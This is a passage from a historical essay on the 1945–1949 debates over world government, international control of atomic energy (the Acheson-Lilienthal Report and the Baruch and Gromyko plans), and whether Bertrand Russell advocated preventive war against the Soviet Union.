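| Partial federation | The same as in a security authority, but only for those who join | Outsiders keep everything and face a much stronger neighbour |

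Every version of world government would have taken away a state's power to defend itself. The American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy would have required much less, and governments could not agree even on that.

### The quarrel with the Soviet scientists

In November 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists, the physicists Sergei Vavilov and Abram Ioffe and the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov, published an open letter to Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. In 1948 the Emergency Committee reprinted the letter and his reply as the pamphlet *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* and *A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*.

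The four men treated Einstein with respect but told him that he was helping the wrong people. They thought a world state would be a cover for American business, which wanted free access to every market and saw national independence as an obstacle. The Soviet people had fought off foreign armies to keep their independence, and colonial peoples were only now gaining theirs. The four also doubted that elections to a world parliament would be fair, because they believed wealth decided elections in capitalist countries. They saw a federation without the Soviet Union as plainly hostile.

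They were not free to write anything else, though that tells us little about whether their arguments were sound. Vavilov was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at the height of Stalin's rule, and his brother Nikolai, a famous geneticist, had starved to death in prison in 1943 (Kojevnikov 1996, *President of Stalin's Academy*).

Einstein replied that he understood why the Soviet Union had kept apart, given its history, and that he agreed with much of the Soviet scientists' criticism of capitalism. But he thought socialism would not end the struggle for power between states. He found it odd that people who disliked anarchy in the economy were "passionate advocates of anarchy" among nations. He wanted a world authority for security alone and did not see how it would threaten anyone's social system. He wrote that "the objective of avoiding total destruction must have priority over any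 other objective."

Einstein had the stronger case on the general point but was vulnerable on the specific one, as he had half admitted. His *Atlantic* article of that month allowed that the Russians might be "partly right" to fear for their social structure. It rejected democratic tests for membership but required each country's people to elect its representatives by secret ballot. A genuine choice of candidates would have threatened Stalin's rule, but without one the representatives would still have answered to their governments, which Einstein wanted to prevent.

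Einstein put his hope in persuasion. He thought that if Americans forced their leaders to make a sincere offer, it "might work a kind of miracle in Russian thinking". In 1948 the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille sent him a plan to enforce world peace, and Einstein still replied that the Russians should find it in their own interest to join. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes his expectation that they would then take part "without compulsion". But Bertrand Russell had written to him in 1947 that any attempt to conciliate Russia was "useless". The argument for world government does not settle what to do if a great power refuses. Among people who accepted all seven steps, some favored waiting for a change of mind, some building a rival bloc and some applying force.

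### Community and tyranny

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote widely on politics, gave the best-known criticism of the idea in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that people do not create governments simply by deciding to, although a conqueror may impose one, and that governments can do only a limited amount to turn their subjects into a community. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers because most people obey the law without being forced to, out of shared habits and loyalties that the world as a whole lacks.

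The federalists often cited the American constitution as a precedent, and Cousins developed the comparison when he expanded his editorial into a book. Niebuhr answered that the thirteen states had already fought a war together, and that they wrote of "a more perfect union" in their constitution because some union already existed. He also doubted that fear would unite nations, since peoples had often joined together because they feared a common enemy, but he knew of none that had united because they feared one another.

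One reply was that institutions shape feeling as well as depend on it. The philosopher Susanne Langer, in *World Law and World Reform* (1951), called political institutions the greatest and steadiest symbols of moral values, and thought morality stopped at the border because government did. She wrote, "Our interests are global, our consciences are tribal." More modestly, the New Zealand Listener's *Physic for a Sick World* (1946) conceded that a world with no common language might prove impossible to govern, but asked for an "honest try" because the alternative was extinction.

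Langer was surely right that influence runs both ways, since governments helped to create many nations. But this usually took generations and much coercion, and the federalists thought the bomb left only a few years. The American example also supports their case less than they supposed, because the United States fought its bloodiest war among its own states, 72 years after its federal government began.

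There is also evidence against the claim that only a higher authority can prevent war. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues studied neighbours that had stopped preparing to fight each other. They found that countries that kept separate governments had often reached this point more easily than those that merged. Norway and Sweden, for example, have been at peace with each other since 1814, although they dissolved their union in 1905. No comparable trust existed between Washington and Moscow in 1947, so this was not a ready alternative to world government.

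A simpler objection was that a world government might become a tyranny. Einstein admitted in 1945 that he shared this fear: "Do I fear the tyranny of a world government? Of course I do." But he feared another war more, and thought any government was certain to be evil to some extent. Weighing the two dangers properly would require knowing how likely each was. A government that nobody could leave, with the only army and the only atomic bombs, could keep the peace very well, and for the same reasons it would be almost impossible to overthrow. The Chicago committee tried to deal with this through its Guardians and Tribune, but their decisions would still have depended on the obedience of the world's only armed force.

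### Brodie's alternative

Bernard Brodie, a Yale political scientist who had written on naval strategy, accepted most of the scientists' facts but drew a different conclusion. In his chapters on strategy in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he also edited, he agreed that no adequate defence existed and that one to ten bombs could destroy any city. He expected other powers to be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years. The American military establishment had existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

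Brodie argued that a government expecting atomic retaliation would have no reason to attack, because even if it won, it would suffer more than any defeated country had in the past. The threatened country had to be able to strike back after losing its cities, so Brodie wanted its retaliatory force dispersed, protected and able to operate without help from them. Because he thought "the prediction is more important than the fact," a good chance of retaliation was enough, or even a belief that there was a good chance.

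He also saw that the number of bombs a country had would matter less than before. If 2,000 bombs could wreck an enemy's whole economy, a country with 6,000 would gain little from the extra 4,000. Franck's committee had feared that a weaker rival, expecting to fall behind, would be tempted to strike suddenly, but Brodie thought such a rival could feel safe as long as enough of its bombs would survive an attack.

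The weakest point in the case for world government was the assumption that governments would remain as willing to fight as ever, even though the bomb made war much more terrible. Leaders may instead become much more careful, and then the first three steps of the argument count against the fourth. Einstein came close to admitting this in 1947. He wanted the United States to keep making bombs to deter an atomic attack, but to promise never to use them first, and he wanted the United Nations to have bombs for the same purpose. He never explained why deterrence would work well enough to justify a stockpile but not well enough to keep the peace.

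In 1946 there were reasons to doubt that deterrence would work. Nobody had tested it between two atomic powers, and no country yet had the protected forces that Brodie described. His theory depended on leaders who could weigh the consequences of an attack, kept control of their weapons and knew who had attacked them. A bomb smuggled into a harbour, which worried the scientists greatly, might be impossible to trace. Even a small yearly chance of failure would add up over time.

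Some of the sceptics later found this argument more persuasive. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known American theorist of power politics, had written in 1948 that lasting peace required a world state, but that no such state was possible until a world community existed. Campbell Craig's *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003) traces how the hydrogen bomb changed Morgenthau's thinking. By the early 1960s he considered a world state necessary, though he still could not say how anyone would build it.

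## How far did governments go towards international control of the bomb?

Governments negotiated for more than three years over an authority above states for one industry, atomic energy, but they never negotiated over a world government. In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its bombs and hand its atomic plants over to such an authority.

### How the idea became American policy

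Truman publicly committed himself to international control within two months of Hiroshima. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes what followed. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic science with any country that did the same, but would hold back industrial knowledge until safeguards existed, because much of it would also help a country to make bombs. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. In December Byrnes, now Secretary of State, won Soviet agreement in Moscow by accepting that the commission would answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

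Zaidi and Dafoe attribute much of the speed to the shock of the bomb, the feeling after a terrible war that ordinary politics had failed, and the prestige of the scientists who wanted control. Officials also had other reasons. Byrnes had expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, and he turned to cooperation when it did not. He also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department and away from Congress. Some supporters calculated that if the talks failed, the public would blame Moscow.

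Stimson's views changed more than most. At the end of 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government in return for atomic information. By September 1945, about to retire, he was proposing a simple covenant in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, the West would not use its own, and the West would share the peaceful uses. He suggested no way to check compliance.

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee to work out a policy. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired it, and its members included Bush, Conant and Groves. Acheson wanted technical advice, so the committee took on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity agency. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist on the board, and he did the most to shape its plan. The other three members came from industry. The board worked almost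 full time for more than seven weeks and on 16 March finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

### The trouble with inspection

The board rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Its main reason was that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A reactor that heats a power station also makes plutonium, so whether the reactor was legal would depend on what its owner meant to do with the plutonium, which inspectors cannot see.

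Inspectors would also have to follow the uranium from the mine onward, since the board thought no single check would be reliable enough. That would take a great many highly trained people, and the board doubted that good scientists would want to work as policemen. It also expected that so many foreigners inspecting a country's industry would cause friction everywhere, and that Americans would dislike it as much as anyone.

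Rivalry was a deeper problem. If every country ran its own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first. Advocates of world government used the same argument to claim that a treaty on atomic weapons would not hold. The board wanted a much smaller remedy than they did. It would take the dangerous plants out of national hands but leave national armies alone.

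### What the Authority would own

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the plants that enriched uranium, the reactors that made plutonium in quantity, and the stocks of both materials. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could run small research reactors under licence, as well as power stations whose fuel could not easily be turned into a bomb. The Authority would have to make much of that fuel. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes, the board estimated that each kilowatt of capacity in these power stations would need about a kilowatt in the Authority's own reactors to support it.

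Under this arrangement nobody would have to guess a country's intentions. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so a country that opened its own mine would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for. The board called such a violation a "red light". Inspectors would still have to look for secret mines and plants, but the board believed that no country could hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb. Conant and Groves thought the board understated the need for inspection, and Lilienthal softened some of the wording.

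The Authority's research was part of the safeguard. An organisation that only policed others would fall behind, and a cheat might find a new method first. By doing research, the Authority could keep up and attract good scientists, who could advise the licensed plants they visited as well as inspect them.

The board also wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. A seizure would raise the alarm, and the board thought the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. One member of the group imagined the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff. The other member countries then go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft bomb the plant first. Threatened neighbours could also use the Authority's plants in their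 own region to arm themselves.

Acheson and Conant called the plan a warning device. It gave other countries time, but it worked only if they were willing to use that time to fight. Spreading the plants around the world was also risky. In 1946 the large plants were all in the United States, apart from whatever the Soviet Union was building in secret. If the Authority had spread them and then collapsed, several countries would have gained the means to make bombs.

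### Why denaturing did not work

Like Franck's committee, the board wanted to dilute nuclear fuel, a method it called denaturing. The Authority would mix the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element that made it unsuitable for weapons. No chemical process could separate the two, but a reactor could still burn the mixture. Much of the plan's appeal to other countries depended on denaturing, since without it they could own hardly any useful reactors.

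Denaturing uranium only delays its use in bombs. Uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 will not explode, but an enrichment plant can separate them again. Groves called together a group of project scientists to study the question. In a press release (reprinted by Atomic Archive) from their meeting on 9 April, twelve days after the government published the plan, they estimated that a country would need one to three years to build such a plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had a hidden plant would need only months.

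Denaturing hardly works with plutonium. The spoiling isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, give off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. This was a serious problem for a design as crude as the Nagasaki bomb, but better designs get round it, and American tests in the late 1940s proved some of them. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that several of the scientists advising the board already knew this in 1946. The board had warned in its text that new methods might change what was safe, but many readers took denaturing for a solution.

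The board's other technical premise was that uranium was rare enough for one body to control all of it. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised the American delegation, doubted this from the start. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling the mines was no longer practical, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. An Authority founded in 1946 would therefore have had to depend more and more on inspection, which the board thought could never be enough.

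Few scientists examined these weaknesses at the time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, concluded that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into winning civilian control at home than into analysing their government's international plans.

### The Baruch Plan and the Gromyko Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for Lilienthal's board. The board's members and Acheson's committee declined to go on working under him. He took most of his advisers from banking. He opened the talks on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

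He kept the Authority but changed other parts of the board's plan. Mining companies had objected to international ownership, so he let private or national owners keep their mines under the Authority's supervision. He added punishments for a list of offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect an offender. He reckoned the plan gave three months to a year of warning, which he thought too short for a debate.

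Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought the quarrel over the veto pointless, because the final punishment for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other powers could choose whether to fight whatever the Security Council decided. The United States had supported the veto in 1945 because it would not let other countries order its forces into war. As Wu points out, a Senate committee took the same position in 1948. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there.

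Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech by proposing a treaty against making or using atomic weapons, under which countries would destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would then organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to make sure that countries obeyed.

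| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Owners keep them under the Authority's supervision | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Violations | A warning, after which states decide what to do | Fixed penalties, up to war | Each state's own laws, with other sanctions to be worked out later |
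| Veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment | Kept |
| American bombs | The US government decides when to stop making them | The United States gives them up once control works | Destroyed within three months |

### Who would be exposed at each stage

Both governments had accepted in Moscow that control would have to come in stages. Their order mattered because each step would leave one side weaker if the agreement then broke down.

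The Americans wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium. That would have required little of them, since they would go on making bombs in the meantime and their main plants were no secret. Soviet officials would have had to show foreigners where their uranium was, how far their own project had got, and how badly the war had damaged the country. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have withdrawn after the survey.

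In the middle stages the Authority would have taken over the mines and plants. The United States would have handed over factories and much information, but it would still have had finished bombs and the only people with experience of making them. The Soviet Union would have stopped its own work, so a breakdown at this point would have set it back by years.

The Americans would have been in real danger only in the last stage. They had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in Europe. Bush argued that if control came all at once, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. A few hidden Soviet bombs would also matter far more once the American ones were gone. Perhaps for these reasons, the American delegates never gave a date for this stage. They said it would come when the safeguards protected everyone. In July, during the talks, the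 United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific.

Gromyko's proposed sequence reversed this. The United States would have given up its bombs within three months, while nobody could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Control would have required a second agreement, which the Soviet side admitted nobody could guarantee. But the Americans would have kept their plants. When the two sides argued in 1947 over how to dispose of the bombs, the American delegate said the real danger was the nuclear material inside them, which the Soviet text left uncontrolled. With that material and those plants, the United States could have rearmed faster than anyone else.

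Hardly anyone in the debate knew how few bombs the United States had. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about seven in early 1946, when one military plan assumed 196. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how small the stockpile was.

### The vote of December 1946

By late July Gromyko had rejected the American proposals, as a whole and in their separate parts. The delegates then asked a technical committee whether control was possible. The committee found no scientific reason to think it impossible, but did not address the politics. On 31 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that followed most of the American ideas. Ten members voted for it and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the abstentions amounted to a refusal. Baruch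 resigned soon afterwards.

In 1947, as the talks dragged on, the Soviet Union offered to accept periodic inspection of plants that a country had declared, but it would not allow inspectors to be stationed on its territory and said almost nothing about finding secret plants. Oppenheimer himself asked the American delegate that year to withdraw from the negotiations. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the summer of 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet bomb.

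### Why the talks failed

Historians now doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. After August 1945 he was fully committed to getting his own bomb, thought he could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Forty years later Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have gone ahead with a Soviet bomb, because Stalin knew that Truman would keep the American ones. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this account. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

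American support was weak too. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. Baruch believed that the United States could get its own terms if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in *The Quick and the Dead*, Williams 2005). His confidence depended on the American monopoly lasting a long time. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on an effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which was secret, so other officials could not check his reasoning. Anyone who believed him had little reason to make concessions, since the United States seemed safe without an agreement for many years.

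A third obstacle would have remained even with more willing leaders. Bohr had hoped that openness would create trust, but openness also helps an enemy choose targets. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets to American bomber crews and the Soviet Union's postwar weakness to American diplomats. Wu quotes a historian who thought that Western ignorance of Soviet conditions was one of Stalin's greatest assets. When a member of Acheson's committee suggested that the plan might open up Soviet society, Acheson replied that talks about atomic energy could not settle such a large question.

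### Would better terms have mattered?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have prevented it. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two countries of equal strength. They acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

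Others think the Americans wasted whatever chance there was. Nuclear Policy 101 suggests that Moscow might have taken the sound parts of the plan more seriously if the United States had not insisted on early inspections and an end to the veto. Oppenheimer complained in 1948 that the Americans had left the matter to United Nations committees instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a history of the talks before he became a senator, argued that Stalin might have given way on inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere. There was also a small opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not explore what this meant.

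The United States would have lost almost nothing by dropping the veto clause, if the clause's critics were right that it was useless, and Gromyko would no longer have had his easiest objection. But he also called international ownership "thoroughly vicious" and rejected the inspections that any version of the plan required. Lilienthal's board had proposed both ownership and inspections, so going back to its text would not have satisfied him. Better terms probably would not have produced the Authority, but they might have led to some smaller agreement, or at least shown more clearly who was refusing what.

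Zaidi and Dafoe also list force among the things that might have changed the outcome. The United States could have destroyed the Soviet atomic project, or used threats to make Stalin stop it. Some people who had hoped for international control came to recommend such measures while the United States was the only country with the bomb.

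## Did Bertrand Russell call for atomic war on the Soviet Union?

Several times between 1945 and 1949, Bertrand Russell publicly urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and he was prepared for the West to carry out the threat. He never publicly proposed attacking the Soviet Union without first giving it the chance to accept. Philosophers and biographers still disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war, and Russell made the dispute worse by giving several different accounts of what he had said.

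The proposal shocked people who thought of him as a pacifist, but his pacifism had always allowed exceptions. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) traces its development. Russell opposed the First World War, but he believed even then that wars would end only when a world authority could enforce obedience. In 1936 he urged people to refuse to fight in the European war that seemed to be coming. He changed his mind in 1940, and by 1943 he held that a very few wars were worth fighting. He also came to think he had been wrong to support appeasing Hitler. He had disliked the Soviet government since visiting Russia in 1920, and after 1945 he thought it was taking over the role of the Nazis.

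### Three statements in 1945

*The Atomic Bomb* (Russell 1945), an article Russell was still writing when he heard about Nagasaki, already argued for forcing the nations into a world government. On 1 September he wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that he expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb soon. He told her that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the bomb to set up a world empire. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this and that it would not happen.

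Seven weeks later he published a milder version of the idea in *Cavalcade*, a popular British magazine. He wanted a confederation of nations, including the Soviet Union, that would control armaments. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) lists the four conditions under which Russell would have allowed this confederation to go to war: a state had refused to join and there was no prospect of persuading it peacefully, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the world government was democratic, and the aim was a system that made wars less likely. Russell thought the Soviet Union might hesitate and then agree. If it did not, he wrote, the conditions would all hold, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". A casus belli is an event that justifies a war, so he was describing a war that would not be a response to an attack.

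At the end of the article he admitted that his plan was utopian, because the United States would have to give up sovereignty too. As a fallback, he suggested that the United States keep its atomic monopoly and protect any country that allied with it and made no atomic bombs of its own. Perkins sees this as a forecast of NATO, which the Western allies founded four years later.

On 28 November Russell spoke about the bomb in the House of Lords and made no threats (Hansard, 1945). He explained how an atomic explosion might set off a far more violent one in hydrogen, seven years before the first test of such a device. He expected the Soviet Union to have good atomic bombs within a few years. In the meantime he would give it the secret in return for real cooperation, with Britain and America seeking no advantage for themselves. He favoured firmness over begging, but he could not "really doubt"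 that Soviet leaders would see the danger if someone explained it frankly and kept it apart from politics. Like Bohr, he thought scientists might make the first approach. The speech is hard to reconcile with the *Cavalcade* article unless he regarded the threat as a last resort.

### The disagreement with Einstein

After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, Russell often returned to the threat. In a November 1947 magazine article, he asked America to organise a "Grand Alliance" of countries willing to accept international control. He expected that every country except the Soviet Union and its satellites would join, and that the alliance could then put enough pressure on Moscow to compel agreement.

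Einstein admired the article and offered to have the Emergency Committee reprint it as a pamphlet if Russell would make some changes. Blitz found the pages that Einstein had marked and matched them to his letter. Einstein thought the Soviet Union had understandable reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan, because of the order of its stages and because so many foreign inspectors might upset the country's "inner balance". He also disliked a passage in which Russell seemed to say that Moscow refused control because it hoped to win an atomic war later. He warned that printing it would increase the danger of a preventive war, "which already haunts many people here". He also did not want to give America the leading role, because he thought Americans already felt superior enough.

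Russell refused on 24 November. He wrote that the only hope for peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia, and that he did not want to repeat his mistake over appeasement. He explained that he had meant only that Moscow expected to fight a defensive war, but that "the line of action is the same in either case". This missed Einstein's point, which was his worry about what American readers would conclude.

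Blitz traces the quarrel partly to different standards for a justified war. Einstein thought war was justified only against an enemy that wanted to destroy life for its own sake, as the Nazis had, while Russell thought a threat to civilisation was enough. They also differed over Stalin, whom Einstein hoped to move with a sincere offer and Russell with a threat, though neither had much evidence.

### From hope to doubt

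Nine days after writing to Einstein, Russell sounded more confident in public. In an address to the Royal Empire Society on 3 December 1947, he imagined an alliance powerful enough to invite Russia to join on the alliance's terms and add that otherwise "we shall go to war with you". He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided the war came soon. *Europe's Fate in New War*, a newspaper article on Papers Past, reports a lecture he gave in Amsterdam that October, in which he expected a later war to leave western Europe as only a site for military outposts. Soviet troops would occupy the Continent, American troops would occupy Britain, and each side would bomb what the other held.

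Russell became less confident in the threat after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In March he still recommended it but offered "no opinion" on whether Moscow would give way. In April he listed six possible futures in the magazine *Horizon*. In his view the best was an agreement to divide the world into two zones, and the next best was an early war that America won. He thought such an agreement unlikely and expected war, but in the article he recommended only building up Western Europe.

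In May he answered Walter Marseille, the psychoanalyst who had also sent Einstein his plan for enforcing peace. According to BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, Marseille had quoted Russell on using force to make Russia cooperate. Russell (1948) replied that he agreed with all of Marseille's assumptions. He thought their proposals were in effect the same, because the compulsory inspection Marseille wanted would legally be an act of war.

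Russell wrote that military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, and that the West should wait a few years while Europe recovered. If war came before then, he expected the Soviet Union to send almost all educated Europeans to labour camps, where most would die. He thought America would have to drop its first atomic bombs on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

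The statement that caused the most trouble came on 20 November 1948, at Westminster School in London. In his talk there, Russell said that the West could only strengthen its alliance as fast as possible and hope that the Russians would see they could not win a war. A listener then asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell answered that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", there were three alternatives. The West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win with frightful destruction, or submit. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him.

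The *Observer* reported this under the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb", and the Communist *Daily Worker* ran "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". Russell wrote to the *Observer* that he had not urged immediate war, but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force if necessary and to make that plain to Russia. When he corrected the text for publication, one of his few changes was to italicize the words about Russian policy.

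Half a century later Nigel Lawson, who had been in the audience as a schoolboy and later became a British finance minister, remembered the talk as a call for a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, reminded him that Russell had been talking about what would happen if war came, and Lawson replied that Russell had expected it to come. Lawson was right that Russell generally expected war, since Russell had predicted it in print that April. But Russell had been answering a question about what would happen in a war, and in the talk he recommended preventing one by being strong.

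### Perkins's three positions

To sort these statements, Perkins distinguishes three positions:

- Unconditional preventive war (PWu): the West ought to make war on the Soviet Union now or very soon.
- Conditional preventive war, expecting agreement (PWc1): the West ought to make war unless the Soviet Union agrees, under threat of war, to international control, and it will probably agree.
- Conditional preventive war, expecting refusal (PWc2): the same policy, but the Soviet Union will probably not agree.

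| Text | What Russell proposed | What he expected of Moscow | Perkins's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Brenan, September 1945 | Nothing; he describes an American war for world empire and declines to advocate it | No offer in question | PWu, rejected |
| *Cavalcade*, October 1945 | Join the confederation or face war | Perhaps hesitation, then agreement | PWc1 |
| House of Lords, November 1945 | Frank talks, with no threat | Agreement | None |
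| Royal Empire Society, December 1947 | Join the alliance or face war | Probable agreement | PWc1 |
| Letter to Marseille, May 1948 | The same threat, preferably after Europe has rearmed | Refusal | PWc2 |
| Westminster School, November 1948 | A stronger alliance, and early war rather than late if Soviet policy does not change | Possible change in the face of Western strength | No open ultimatum; at most conditional, and nearer PWc1 |

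Perkins finds no text in which Russell advocated unconditional preventive war, and only the letter to Marseille clearly advocates threatening war while expecting the threat to lead to one. He considers a third position, threatening war without expecting it to follow, the least objectionable of the three because its advocate does not expect the policy to cause a war.

But whether the label PWc1 fits depends on what Russell believed, and the evidence for his optimism comes mostly from his public statements. By late November 1947, as Perkins notes, he was telling Einstein that there was little hope of peace. So PWc1 fits what Russell told his audience in the 3 December address better than what he had just told Einstein.

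### Threatening war and advocating it

Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that "preventive war" is the wrong phrase for any of Russell's public statements. In his view, Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he will face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who later asks the court for a death sentence wants that sentence. Blitz also cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that it can be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do.

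Hare's argument does not help Russell much, since Russell did not think that carrying out the threat would be wrong. He believed that an early war would be better than a later one. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, therefore complains that Blitz makes the proposal sound too harmless. Blitz's original formula was that the West should threaten war if Russia refused the Baruch Plan, which leaves open what the West should do if the threat fails. But "war unless they agree" means war if they refuse, and Russell said so explicitly in his address of December 1947.

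Blitz, in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, answers that going to war would have been a second decision, because circumstances can change after a government makes a threat. He contrasts two recent American wars. The Taliban government in Afghanistan could, at least in theory, have avoided attack by giving up al-Qaeda's leaders, while President Bush admitted that nothing the Iraqi government did would prevent an invasion. Blitz likens Russell's policy to the Afghan case. The comparison shows that an ultimatum differs from a plain decision to attack, but it gives less reassurance that Russell's policy would have avoided war, since the Taliban refused and the United States invaded.

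The philosopher Douglas Lackey judged Russell more harshly. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, called the *Cavalcade* article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". Russell wanted to issue an ultimatum first, but Lackey thought that because it would demand that the Soviet Union give up its national sovereignty, there was almost no difference between this conditional call for war and an unconditional one. Perkins replies that Russell asked the Soviet Union to give up only the right to arm and make war, that it could have kept socialism, and that accepting such terms is very different from losing an atomic war.

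Perkins describes Russell's terms correctly, but they would have looked much worse to Stalin. He had refused even the Baruch Plan's inspections, and Russell's terms would have made him submit to an armed force he did not control. A public threat could also have made it harder for him to agree. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion by patient resistance, warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to yield even when they saw that yielding was sensible. Blitz thinks Russell's case is weaker because he never answered Kennan.

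In his *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996), Lackey went further and denied that Russell's expectations mattered. He imagined two murderers, each of whom has resolved to kill the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. One thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of meeting such a girl, the other 10 per cent, and Lackey finds them equally wicked. Their guilt depends on what they have resolved to do and how likely it really is. He added that a threat works only if the other side believes it, so Truman would have had to either bluff and achieve nothing or commit himself to mass killing.

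Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, adds a third murderer, who makes the same resolution although he is 95 per cent sure of meeting such a girl. He is surely worse than the other two, if they would have given up the idea at 50 per cent. Perkins also thinks Russell had good reasons for his early optimism, since the war had devastated the Soviet Union, its army was demobilising, and it had no atomic bomb. When Russell began to doubt that Moscow would yield, he stopped advocating the ultimatum in public.

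The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Russell's beliefs matter for deciding how much to blame him, and there Perkins has the better argument. Whether governments should have taken his advice depends on how likely the Soviets actually were to agree and what would have happened if they had refused.

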